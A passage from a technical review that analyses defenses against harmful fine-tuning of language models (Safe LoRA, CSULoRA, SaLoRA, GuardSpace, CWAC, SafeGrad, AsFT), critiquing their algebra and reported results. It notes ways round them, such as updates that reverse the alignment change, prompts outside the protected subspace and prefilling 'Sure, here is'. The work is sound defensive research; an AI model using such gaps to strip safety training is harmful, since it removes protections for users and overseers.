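| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mixed | 3.03% → 45.45% → 8.79% | 50.66% → 49.79% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mixed | 6.36% → 20.61% → 10.30% | 49.37% → 49.04% |
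| Gemma | Mixed | 2.12% → 93.33% → 32.42% | 49.95% → 46.49% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 3.03% → 86.67% → 6.67% | 5.06 → 5.62 |

The first row is the least informative about the method, although it looks like the strongest result. For the purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues applied the operator to every matrix. The repaired Llama-2 matched the model before fine-tuning in attack success and scored 6.34 on MT-Bench, against the original 6.31. Discarding the adapter would have done the same, and would have lost nothing useful because the adapter was trained only on harmful examples. The result therefore can't show whether Safe LoRA removed the harmful part of the update or almost all of it.

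The mixed data is a better test because the projection could also damage the model's ability to summarize, which it learns from the same data. On Llama-2, a threshold of 0.35 selected 7 of the 64 matrices (about 11%) for projection. Attack success fell to 8.79%, close to the 9.70% that the same training produced without any harmful examples, and summary scores fell by less than one point. Llama-3 required projecting more of its matrices, about 35%. Gemma still failed to refuse almost a third of the harmful requests after projection.

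Hsu and colleagues also replaced more matrices as the share of harmful data grew, from 7 at 10% to 18 at 30% and 34 at 50%. Attack success stayed between 8.79% and 12%. They don't say whether one fixed threshold produced all three counts. If they chose each count separately, a provider would need to know how much of a dataset is harmful before repairing the model.

The undefended scores also suggest that the results of this experiment are noisy. With 10% harmful data, LoRA alone gave an attack success rate of 18.18%, against 45.45% in the main experiment, although the paper describes the setting as the same. In the Alpaca row, the attack success rate of 86.67% overstates how unsafe the model was, because most of the answers counted as successes merely lacked a refusal phrase. GPT-4 gave the same answers a mean harmfulness grade of 2.25 out of 5, so at most 31% could have got a 5, even if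 all the others got a 1.

### What the two operators do

The algebra that follows is a derivation from the published formulas, and the paper does not contain it. Suppose $V$ is square and invertible. Then

$$\hat C=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top=V\,V^{-1}(V^\top)^{-1}V^\top=I.$$

An invertible matrix can produce any output vector, so the "alignment subspace" is the entire output space and the exact operator is the identity. It leaves every update unchanged, so each has a similarity of exactly 1, and no threshold below 1 would select any of them.

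This is the usual case for the models in the experiments. The query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B are 4,096 by 4,096, so if training changed all their entries, $V$ would almost certainly be invertible. If the developer had aligned the model with LoRA, $V$ would have low rank and $\hat C$ would be a projection other than the identity. The value matrices of Llama-3-8B have 1,024 outputs and 4,096 inputs, so $V^\top V$ has no inverse and the formula is undefined. A pseudoinverse, which inverts only the nonzero part of a matrix, gives the identity again if $V$ has full rank.

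The fast operator behaves differently. In terms of the strengths $\sigma_i$ and output directions $u_i$ of $V$,

$$C=\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\|V\|_F}\,u_iu_i^\top.$$

$C$ is not a projector, because a projector multiplies every direction by either 0 or 1. $C$ multiplies direction $u_i$ by $\sigma_i^2/\|V\|_F$, which can be any non-negative number. For example, if $V=\mathrm{diag}(0.2,\,0.1)$, then $\|V\|_F=\sqrt{0.05}\approx0.224$. The exact operator leaves an update unchanged, but the fast operator $C$ keeps only $0.04/0.224\approx18\%$ of its first component and $0.01/0.224\approx4\%$ of its second.

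Multiplying $V$ by ten preserves its directions and their relative strengths, so a real projection would not change. But the fast operator's factors become 179% and 45%, so it enlarges the first component instead of shrinking it. How much Safe LoRA removes therefore depends on how far alignment training moved the weights, which has no obvious connection to how much of an update is harmful.

For a large matrix the factors are probably tiny. They sum to $\|V\|_F$ because the squared strengths sum to $\|V\|_F^2$, so their average in a $d$ by $d$ matrix is $\|V\|_F/d$, the root-mean-square entry of $V$. If alignment training changed a typical weight by 0.001, an assumed value, the fast operator's average factor would be 0.001. It would keep only 4% of the adapter's component along a direction that held 1% of $V$'s squared size. Under that assumption, applying $C$ to all 64 matrices would nearly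 delete the adapter, which would explain why Llama-2 returned to its original scores. Hsu and colleagues ran no scale-matched or random-subspace control.

### Why did the exact operator work?

If the exact operator is the identity, it should leave the damaged Llama-2's harmfulness grade at 4.66, but Hsu and colleagues report a grade of 1.18 with it. The fast operator gives a grade of 1.055 and an MT-Bench score of 6.34, compared with 5.96 for the exact operator. These fast-operator figures match the headline scores for purely harmful data, so the headline result evidently comes from the fast operator, which isn't a projector.

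Numerical rank is the most likely explanation for the 1.18. Forming $V^\top V$ squares the ratio between the strongest and weakest directions. If the strongest is 10,000 times the weakest, the ratio becomes 100 million, too large for single-precision arithmetic, which has about seven significant digits. A plain inverse then contains large errors, and a pseudoinverse routine may treat the weakest directions as zero. Either way, the computed operator is no longer the identity. But losing a few dozen directions would barely change a typical update spread over 4,096, so this explanation requires either large errors or a cutoff that discards much of the space. Hsu and colleagues don't report the singular values of $V$ or the precision of the calculation, which would show whether the explanation is correct.

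The later *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the exact formula, which it describes in terms of the pseudoinverse. For each matrix, the method measures the distance between $\Delta W$ and $\hat C\Delta W$, and deletes the entire update if the distance is large. If $\hat C$ were the identity, every distance would be zero. Yet on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where all the adapted matrices are square, pruning cut attack success from 25.32% to 6.92%.

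Their computed operator may also differ from the identity, or the distances may consist of rounding error. Larger updates tend to produce larger rounding errors, so in the second case the method would be deleting the largest updates, and $V$ would have almost no effect on the choice. The distance score does not prevent this, because it adjusts every matrix's raw distance by the same model-wide average and spread, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

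### What the similarity score misses

If $P$ is a true projector, the similarity equals $\|P\Delta W\|_F/\|\Delta W\|_F$, the share of the update's length that the projection keeps. A threshold of 0.35 would then select only updates that lose more than 65% of their length, or about 88% of their squared length. Projecting these updates would have a similar effect to deleting them.

With the fast operator, the score no longer measures that share. In the earlier example, $V=\mathrm{diag}(0.2,\,0.1)$, the operator shrinks an update that lies entirely along the weaker direction to 4% of its size but doesn't change its direction, so the similarity is 1 and Safe LoRA keeps the whole update. The score is low only when an update mixes directions that the operator scales by very different factors.

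The score also ignores sign, as any projection does. In this example the update $-V$, which reverses the alignment change, has a similarity of 0.94, far above any threshold that Hsu and colleagues use. They describe $V$ as a single vector in the space of all weight matrices. An inner product with that vector would distinguish the two directions, since it is positive if an update pushes further along the alignment change and negative if it reverses it. But $\hat C$ and $C$ act on the output space of each matrix, so the sign is lost.

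Hsu and colleagues use a different measure, the distance between $\Delta W$ and $C\Delta W$, to justify replacing every update when the data is purely harmful. The harmful adapters were farther from their projections than the Alpaca adapter was. But if $C$ shrinks updates almost to nothing, this distance is roughly the size of the update, and a large harmless update would look just as suspicious.

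### Soft shrinkage on both sides

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) fixes the problem of the invertible matrix by keeping only the strongest directions of $V$, enough to hold 95% of its squared size. The output directions give a projector $P_L$ and the input directions give a projector $P_R$. Multiplying $V$ by a constant changes neither projector.

The two projectors divide each update into four blocks. $P_L\Delta W P_R$ lies inside the retained subspace on both sides, two mixed blocks lie inside on one side only, and the last lies outside on both. CSULoRA keeps the first block whole. For every other block $b$, it looks for a replacement $X_b$ that stays close to the original $\Delta W_b$ without being large:

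$$\min_{X_b}\ \tfrac12\|X_b-\Delta W_b\|_F^2+\tfrac12\lambda_b\|X_b\|_F^2.$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $X_b=\Delta W_b/(1+\lambda_b)$. The penalty $\lambda_b$ is the block's squared size divided by the sum of the first block's squared size and 5% of the whole update's squared size. A block much smaller than the first stays almost unchanged, while a dominant block shrinks sharply.

Suppose the first block holds 20% of an update's squared size, the two mixed blocks 30% each and the last block 20%. The reference is $20+5=25$, so the penalty is 1.2 for each mixed block and 0.8 for the last. CSULoRA keeps 45% of the length of each mixed block and 56% of the last, and the whole update keeps about 62% of its length. The 5% term caps each penalty at 20, so every block keeps at least 1/21 of its length at this stage.

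The corrected matrix can have up to twice the rank of the original adapter. CSULoRA therefore keeps only the strongest components, up to the original rank, so that the result fits into the same LoRA file.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two models on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, CSULoRA reduced attack success from 60.58% to 1.73%, but it also reduced the average score on an instruction-following test from 82.96% to 79.20%. The model scored 73.57% before fine-tuning, so CSULoRA kept 60% of the gain from fine-tuning. On Gemma-3-4B, attack success fell from 48.85% to 1.35% and the instruction-following score rose slightly. The researchers counted refusals with a pattern matcher, and they acknowledge that this method cannot measure how harmful an answer is. They also acknowledge that $V$ may mix safety with other things the model learned.

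The 95% rule doesn't guarantee a small subspace. If all 4,096 directions of $V$ were equally strong, the rule would keep 3,892 of them, and an update pointing in random directions would have about 90% of its squared size in the protected block. CSULoRA would then barely change the update. The large drop in attack success suggests that $V$ is more concentrated than this, or that the updates mostly avoid its strong directions. The drop could also be due only to the updates being smaller, since the experiments include no scale-matched control.

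CSULoRA also has the sign problem. The strongest components of $-V$ lie entirely in the first block, which the method leaves unchanged. An attacker who could construct $-V$ as an update would therefore keep most of its effect, although ordinary training on harmful examples may never produce such an update.

### Using the subspace only to find damaged layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, take over Safe LoRA's fast operator but use it only as a detector. They fine-tune a second adapter on harmful prompts with safe answers. Wherever the similarity falls below the threshold, they replace the task update $\Delta W_f$ with a weighted average that includes the corresponding safe update $\Delta W_s$:

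$$\Delta W_{\text{merge}}=\alpha\,\Delta W_f+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s.$$

The scale of $V$ no longer matters, because cosine similarity does not depend on it. The best thresholds lay between 0.6 and 0.8, and the method merged 28 to 34 updates per model. The choice of layers matters a great deal. When Djuhera and colleagues selected them by Euclidean distance instead, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 78.5% to 42.1%, and it gave more harmful answers.

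Djuhera and colleagues say the threshold catches updates "sufficiently orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction", but the formula doesn't support the claim about opposed updates. All the factors in $C$ are non-negative, so the similarity can never be negative, and an update that directly reverses alignment can score close to 1.

SafeMERGE's results are also weak evidence about the geometry, because the safe adapter brings in new information. On three of the four models trained on mathematics, the merged model gave fewer harmful answers than the original aligned model. Undoing the damage could at most restore the original model's safety, so the further improvement presumably came from the extra safety examples. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) drops $V$. It trains a recovery adapter on two layers with 100 safety examples and switches it on only for prompts whose activations resemble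 those of harmful prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B this cut unsafe answers from 11.54% to 0.08% with almost no loss of accuracy, but the provider has to control how the model runs, not just its weights.

### Safe LoRA in other hands

All three successors that use $V$ include Safe LoRA as a baseline, which gives an independent check on the method. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded. The studies use different data and scorers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

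| Model | Successor tested | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safe Pruning LoRA | 5.2% | 25.3% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Gemma-7B | Safe Pruning LoRA | 9.3% | 70.5% | 33.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SafeMERGE | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeMERGE | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | SafeMERGE | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
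| Llama-3.2-3B | CSULoRA | 2.7% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | CSULoRA | 2.5% | 48.9% | 4.0% | 1.4% |

Safe LoRA helps in six of the seven rows, so its benefit is not limited to one laboratory's experiments. The exception is Llama-3.2-3B. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, the default in the released code, on both of their models. Safe LoRA restored nearly all the lost refusal on Gemma. On Llama it restored none and lowered the task score by two points, so it did change some updates, but evidently the wrong ones or by the wrong amount. At 0.35, the value from Hsu and colleagues' summarization experiment, it selected hardly any updates. The algebra gives a plausible reason for these uneven results, since both the similarity and the amount of shrinking depend on how $V$'s strength is distributed in a particular model.

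In the pruning rows, Ao and colleagues delete the selected updates outright. Their models refuse slightly more often than with Safe LoRA and score slightly better on summarization. The two methods select matrices by different criteria, so these results don't isolate the effect of deleting rather than projecting. Still, if the part of an update inside the alignment subspace helped with the task, deleting it should have lowered the summarization score. Because it didn't, the benefit of Safe LoRA may come mostly from choosing a few updates to weaken. Lee and colleagues later compared a projection in the style of Safe LoRA with a scale-matched control.

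## Constraining updates during training

Safe LoRA and its successors repair an update after training, so the model loses whatever the repair removes. A provider that runs the training can instead constrain updates from the first step, and the optimizer will then fit the task as well as it can within the remaining directions. It will also fit any harmful examples in the data this way. A constraint during training therefore depends more on exclusivity than a later repair does, even when nobody is deliberately attacking it.

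Researchers have constrained what the update can produce, which inputs it responds to, and the gradient at each training step.

### Limiting what adapters can write: SaLoRA

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat to separate harmful prompts with safe replies from benign ones. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the same classifiers' accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer. They concluded that fine-tuning disturbs the features that trigger refusal, and designed SaLoRA to stop adapters from writing to those features.

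Let $X_h$ hold the activations that enter a matrix $W$ on harmful prompts with safe replies. The columns of $U$ are the 32 strongest output directions of $WX_h$, which is the same calculation as in ActSVD. SaLoRA places a fixed matrix after the adapter:

$$C_S=I-UU^\top,\qquad \Delta W=C_S(BA-B_0A_0),$$

where $B_0A_0$ is the adapter's starting value. Since $U^\top C_S=0$, the update adds nothing along the 32 directions at any point in training. The procedure has four steps.

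1. Run about 300 harmful prompts with refusals through the model and compute $U$ for each matrix that will get an adapter.
2. Start the adapter from a part of $W$ that is important for the customer's task, and subtract $C_SB_0A_0$ from $W$ so that the model initially behaves as before.
3. Train $A$ and $B$ in the usual way and keep everything else frozen.
4. Multiply $C_S$ into $B$ and save the result along with the starting adapter. The file is twice the size of an ordinary LoRA file.

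Li and colleagues wanted to minimize the dot products between what the adapter adds on harmful prompts and what $W$ already outputs on them. That quantity depends on the trained adapter, which doesn't exist yet, so they minimized an upper bound that contains only $C_S^\top WX_h$. Setting $C_S=0$ would minimize the bound but make the adapter useless. To avoid this, they assumed that the safety features lie in a low-rank space and removed only that space. The number 32 doesn't come from a measurement of safety.

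The table shows the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer, as judged by Llama-Guard-3, after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca with rank-16 adapters.

| Model | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

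These reductions are large, but the test is easy. Alpaca contains no deliberate attack, and the test prompts come from AdvBench, which also supplied the prompts for $U$. The Mistral result is strange, because a method that only preserved safety would not make the model safer than it was originally. Li and colleagues suggest that the safety features become relatively stronger as fine-tuning weakens other features.

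The projector lowers accuracy, but SaLoRA's special starting values more than make up for the loss. With LoRA's ordinary starting values, SaLoRA scored below plain LoRA on eight commonsense reasoning tests. With the special values, it averaged 62.9%, against 59.2% for LoRA at the same rank. PiSSA, a LoRA variant that also starts from dominant components of $W$ but has no safety projector, averaged 61.2% on the reasoning tests. After Alpaca training on Llama-2-7B, however, it gave unsafe answers to 31.7% of the harmful prompts, more than plain LoRA. Such starting values can therefore explain much of SaLoRA's accuracy, but probably not its safety.

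SaLoRA's projector removes only 32 of 4,096 dimensions, so an update pointing in random directions would lose about 0.8% of its squared size. The rest of the update can still change the model's output on harmful prompts by any amount. If SaLoRA works because of its projector, either those 32 directions matter a great deal or fine-tuning updates tend to lie along them much more than chance would predict.

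### Limiting which inputs adapters respond to: GuardSpace

GuardSpace, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, puts the projector on the input side. Here each column of $X$ is the activation that enters a matrix at one token of a harmful prompt. The eigenvectors of $XX^\top$ with eigenvalue zero are the input directions that none of these activations use. If $\hat Q$ has those eigenvectors as its columns, then

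$$P=\hat Q\hat Q^\top,\qquad \Delta W=(BA-B_0A_0)P,\qquad \Delta W X=0.$$

$P$ projects onto the null space of $XX^\top$. This does not restrict what an adapter placed after $P$ can learn about inputs in the null space, but the adapter has no effect on the stored activations.

Before training, GuardSpace records activations on 520 harmful prompts and computes $P$ for each matrix. It then uses 520 prompts from AdvBench to find the 128 components of $W$ that contribute least to the model's output on harmful requests, and initializes the adapter from them. It multiplies this initial adapter by $P$ and subtracts the product from the frozen weights. Training then proceeds as usual, with $P$ fixed in the forward pass.

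Zhang and colleagues tested GuardSpace on training sets of 1,000 examples, usually with 10% harmful data. After training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 56.0% of harmful prompts with plain LoRA and 3.6% with GuardSpace, compared with 2.4% before training. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems was 23.8% with plain LoRA and 28.0% with GuardSpace. With 20% harmful data, the unsafe share with GuardSpace was 2.4%.

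The projector accounts for nearly all of this. With only the special starting point, 52.0% of answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2% with the projector and ordinary starting values.

It's less clear which directions the projector keeps. If the 520 prompts average eight tokens, they supply 4,160 activations, more than the 4,096 input dimensions of an attention matrix in Llama-2-7B. That many activations would normally span the whole space, except in the first layer, where a repeated token always has the same activation. No eigenvalue would then be exactly zero, so $P$ would be the zero matrix and the adapter could learn nothing. But the model's accuracy rose from 13.8% during fine-tuning, so the projector must keep some directions with small nonzero eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues don't give a cutoff or say how many directions remain.

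When Zhang and colleagues built the projector from 120 harmful prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe. With more than about 220 prompts, the share fell to between 4% and 6%. They favor the explanation that more prompts cover more kinds of harmful request. But more prompts also leave fewer directions for the update, so a general restriction on training could produce the same drop. Accuracy stayed stable as the number of prompts grew, which is evidence against a severe restriction.

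### What the null-space constraint guarantees

The equation $\Delta WX=0$ applies to one matrix. The guarantee extends to the whole model if every changed matrix satisfies the equation exactly for every token of the stored prompts.

The proof is by induction over the changed matrices, in the order the model applies them. Nothing before the first changed matrix is different, so on a stored prompt that matrix receives exactly the activations in $X$ and outputs $(W+\Delta W)X=WX$, the same as before. The operations between this matrix and the next changed one are also the same, so the next matrix receives its own stored activations, and the argument repeats. Every activation on the stored prompt is therefore unchanged, including the last, which determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

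This guarantee holds regardless of how long training lasts or what the data contains. An attacker who uploads a thousand harmful examples can't change the model's first token on a stored prompt. Few defenses offer a guarantee this definite, but it is narrow in several ways.

*Other prompts.* For a new activation $x$, the update adds $\Delta W\,x=\Delta W\,Px$, so it responds only to the part of $x$ outside the span of the stored activations. Take the update from the earlier two-by-two example and suppose the only stored activation is $(1,0)$:

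$$\Delta W=\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Delta W\,P=\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The projected update adds nothing for $(1,0)$. For the slightly different input $(1,0.1)$ it adds $(0.2,0)$, and a larger update could add any multiple of that. Only testing can therefore show whether the defense covers an unseen request. GuardSpace's low scores on unseen prompts are good evidence that it covers ordinary harmful requests, but an attacker can look for requests with a larger component in the null space.

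The model's first output token produces new activations, which the defender may not have stored. If the defender also stores the activations from the model's own refusal, and the model always picks its most likely token, the same induction applies to each token of that refusal. The induction does not apply when someone else has started the model's answer with "Sure, here is".

*Small eigenvalues.* Suppose the projector keeps every direction with an eigenvalue of at most $\tau$. Then

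$$\|\Delta WX\|_F^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\,XX^\top\Delta W^\top)\le\tau\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2.$$

The change on the stored activations is no longer zero, and its upper bound grows with the size of the update. Longer training or a higher learning rate can therefore use up the margin. Because the change is nonzero, the next updated matrix receives slightly different inputs, so the induction also fails and errors can build up through the layers.

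### Projecting one matrix and penalizing the rest

In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Peng, Zhang and colleagues combined a null-space projector with a penalty on activations. They call the method Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC).

Their argument for combining the two starts from a single layer. If its weights change by $\Delta W$ and its input by $\Delta h$, the change before the layer's nonlinear function is approximately

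$$W\Delta h+\Delta W\,h.$$

A projector on $\Delta W$ can remove the second term but not the first. They conclude from this that constraining weights alone is not enough. That conclusion is too broad, because on a fixed prompt $\Delta h$ can only come from changes to earlier weights. If a defender constrains every changed matrix exactly, $\Delta h$ is also zero, by the induction above.

CWAC does need the penalty, however, because it trains all of the model's weights but projects the updates of only one matrix in each protected layer, the last one in the MLP. The attention matrices and the other two MLP matrices can still change the activations that reach that matrix, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the whole model.

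Before training, Peng and colleagues build a projector $\Pi$ from the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below a small threshold. They also train a sparse autoencoder and select the 100 dictionary features most closely connected with refusal. Each training step has three parts.

1. Compute the task loss on the customer's data.
2. Run a batch of harmful prompts, measure how far the 100 features have moved from their original values, and add half of the squared difference to the loss.
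3. Compute the gradient of the total, multiply it on the right by $\Pi$ for each protected matrix, and update the weights.

The optimizer may undo part of the third step. Peng and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each entry of a gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size. Suppose a stored activation is $(1,10)$ and a projected gradient row is $(10,-1)$. Their dot product is zero, as the projection requires. AdamW's first step gives both entries the same size, so the direction becomes $(1,-1)$ and its dot product with the stored activation is $-9$. If the code projects gradients before passing them to AdamW, as the published algorithm suggests, the updates do not stay in the null space. SaLoRA and GuardSpace avoid this problem because their projectors are part of the forward pass.

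In the main experiments, with 5,000 harmless training examples, CWAC reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 52.5% to 10.8% on Llama-2-7B and from 64.5% to 24.2% on Mistral-7B. An ablation tested each constraint separately. The table gives the share of unsafe answers averaged over three tasks. These averages were recalculated from the individual scores because two of the published averages don't match them.

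| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Projection only | Activation penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

Projection alone accounts for most of the improvement on every model, and on Mistral it does better than the combination. The results are noisy, however. CWAC's unsafe share on Llama-2-7B after training on SST-2, a sentiment classification task, is 9.9% in the main experiment and 15.8% in the ablation, a gap larger than the difference between projection and the combination on the same model. The accuracy figures are also hard to explain. Projection alone lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6 to 9 points on all four models, but adding the penalty raised it slightly above plain fine-tuning, even though the penalty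 restricts the optimizer further.

CWAC's protection weakens steadily as the share of harmful training data rises. On Llama-2-7B trained on SST-2, the unsafe share was 10.5% with 5% harmful examples and 30.8% with 50%. Raising the learning rate to 0.0001 increased the unsafe share to 68%, compared with 80% for plain fine-tuning. An exact null-space constraint on every matrix would prevent both increases on the stored prompts. The weakening is consistent with CWAC leaving many matrices unconstrained and enforcing its constraint only approximately, although some of it could also come from test prompts that differ from those used to build the projector.

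### Removing conflict from the gradient

A defender can also compare two gradients at each step, one for the customer's task and one for safety, and change the task gradient only when the two conflict. This method accounts for sign, which the projections described so far ignore.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, began by measuring how much the task and safety gradients conflict. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.02 on harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. A negative value means that a step that reduces the task loss increases the safety loss.

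In each step, SafeGrad computes the gradient $g_u$ on a batch of the customer's data and the gradient $g_a$ on a batch from 100 trusted safety examples. If $g_u\cdot g_a<0$, it replaces the task gradient with

$$g_u'=g_u-\frac{g_u\cdot g_a}{\|g_a\|^2}\,g_a.$$

Otherwise $g_u'=g_u$. The final gradient is $g_u'+\rho g_a$, with $\rho=1$ by default. The safety loss here is the KL divergence between the original and current models' predictions, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. It uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, whereas ordinary training on refusals uses only the probability of the correct token.

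For example, let the task gradient be $g_u=(2,-1)$ and the safety gradient be $g_a=(0,1)$. Their dot product is −1, so SafeGrad changes the task gradient to $(2,0)$, and the sum becomes $(2,1)$. Adding the original gradients would give $(2,0)$, which leaves the safety loss unchanged. The corrected step reduces the safety loss as much as $g_a$ alone would, and it keeps the part of the task gradient that doesn't affect safety. This is exact only for very small steps, and AdamW, which Yi and colleagues also use, can reintroduce some of the conflict.

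SafeGrad was tested on Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned on SST-2 with between 5% and 25% harmful data. Plain fine-tuning produced unsafe answers to 49.4% of harmful prompts on average. Mixing safety examples into the data reduced this to 22.8%, and SafeGrad reduced it to 4.0%. Task accuracy was 94.3% with plain fine-tuning and 93.7% with SafeGrad. As the proportion of harmful data increased, the share of unsafe answers with SafeGrad rose only from 3.3% to 4.2%.

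The projection probably doesn't account for most of SafeGrad's result. Even when all the data is harmful, the cosine is −0.16, so the correction removes a component 16% as long as the gradient and leaves a gradient with 98.7% of the original length. At the default of 10% harmful data, interpolating between the published values gives a cosine of about −0.01, so the projection removes almost nothing on average, though individual batches may conflict much more. SafeGrad also adds a full-strength safety gradient at every step, and this safety training could explain a large part of the result.

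Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), from Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, replaces the single safety gradient with a low-rank subspace. If $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are mutually orthogonal directions of length one, each pointing the same way as the safety gradient, SafeGrad's rule extends to

$$g'=g-\sum_{i:\,g\cdot s_i<0}(g\cdot s_i)\,s_i.$$

In outline, each pass of SPF takes the gradient of a refusal and extracts its main directions, which serve as the safety directions. It then computes the task gradient on the customer's batch, removes the components that oppose any safety direction, and updates the model with the rest.

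SPF estimates the safety directions from a single example, so it takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues report that these directions overlap the main ones from a full batch by more than 0.8, much as in *Safety at One Shot*. Again, the overlap doesn't show that the directions are specific to safety.

Unlike *Safety at One Shot*, the SPF paper compares safety gradients with gradients from mathematics and programming tasks, and finds that safety gradients are concentrated in fewer directions. This only partly fills a gap in the earlier evidence, because short texts have low-rank gradients regardless of topic, and refusals tend to be shorter and more alike than worked solutions to mathematics problems. A better comparison would use harmless answers that are as short and uniform as the refusals.

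Zhang and colleagues designed SPF because defenses that combine two losses weaken as training continues. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 100 harmful examples, the strongest of four such defenses allowed 4.6% of attacks to succeed after 5 epochs (passes through the data) and 26.4% after 20. The researchers report that SPF recovers nearly all of the original safety on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and remains effective during long training. A fixed set of safety directions can still become outdated as the model changes.

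### Should a defender keep the safety component or remove it?

Some of these methods constrain updates in opposite ways. SaLoRA removes the part of the update inside its safety subspace. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) favors the part inside the alignment subspace, as Safe LoRA does, but does so during training.

| Method | Source of the subspace | Part it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Aligned minus base weights | Outside |
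| AsFT | Aligned minus base weights | Outside |
| SaLoRA | Outputs on harmful prompts with refusals | Inside |
| GuardSpace, CWAC | Inputs on harmful prompts | Inside |
| SafeGrad, SPF | Gradient of a safety loss | Inside, where it opposes safety |

AsFT adds a penalty to the task loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|(I-C_{\text{al}})\,\Delta W\|^2,\qquad C_{\text{al}}=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

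At each training step, AsFT adds to the task loss the squared size of the part of the update that lies outside the alignment subspace. Averaged over five datasets with 0% to 20% harmful data, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers 21.5% of the time after plain fine-tuning, 6.8% with Safe LoRA and 4.1% with AsFT. Task accuracy was slightly higher with AsFT than with plain fine-tuning, and about two points lower with Safe LoRA. When Peng and colleagues tested AsFT with full fine-tuning, it reduced unsafe answers from 52.5% to 18.9% on Llama-2-7B but only from 42.2% to 29.5% on Gemma-2-9B.

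The two sides may be compatible because they use different subspaces. The alignment matrix $V$ records where alignment training changed the weights, while SaLoRA's $U$ records where the model's output is strongest when it refuses. If SaLoRA's 32 directions lie mostly outside the strong directions of $V$, an update could satisfy both constraints. Measuring the overlap between the two subspaces would test this. It would still not resolve Safe LoRA's sign problem, which AsFT shares.

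Another possibility is that both kinds of method help mainly by making the update smaller. AsFT's formula strongly supports this for AsFT. $C_{\text{al}}$ is the same operator as Safe LoRA's exact one, so the penalty is always zero when $V$ is square and invertible. AsFT would then be plain fine-tuning, which the results rule out. Yang and colleagues also describe $V$ as a single direction. On that reading, $C_{\text{al}}$ keeps one direction out of about 16.8 million for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the penalty applies to almost the whole update. Safe LoRA's fast operator would have much the same effect, because its factors are probably tiny and $I-C$ would be close to $I$. With either the single-direction reading or the fast operator, AsFT is nearly the same as an ordinary penalty on the update's size, $\lambda\|\Delta W\|^2$. It would be a real subspace method only if the computed inverse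 discarded a large share of $V$'s weaker directions.

Yang and colleagues' own measurements also support this. They found an average cosine similarity of 0.00063 between harmful updates and the alignment direction $V$, so more than 99.9999% of a harmful update's squared size lies outside $V$. Nearly any direction in so large a space is almost orthogonal to $V$, so this is weak evidence for their interpretation that the orthogonal directions are the dangerous ones. Their published comparison includes random directions but no harmless updates. They also show that a model stays safe when its weights move a long way along $V$ and quickly becomes unsafe when they move along a harmful update. But training selected the harmful update's direction because it removes refusals, so this result is little evidence about orthogonal directions in general. Earlier work that they cite found that moderate steps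 in random directions, which are also nearly orthogonal to $V$, leave safety intact.

A penalty on update size should hurt performance most on tasks that require large changes to the model. Peng and colleagues saw roughly this with AsFT, which lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 90.3% to 86.6% on news classification and from 75.9% to 40.4% on GSM8K. In the GuardSpace experiments, AsFT instead raised Llama-2-7B's GSM8K accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%, but those experiments used only 1,000 training examples and rank-8 adapters.

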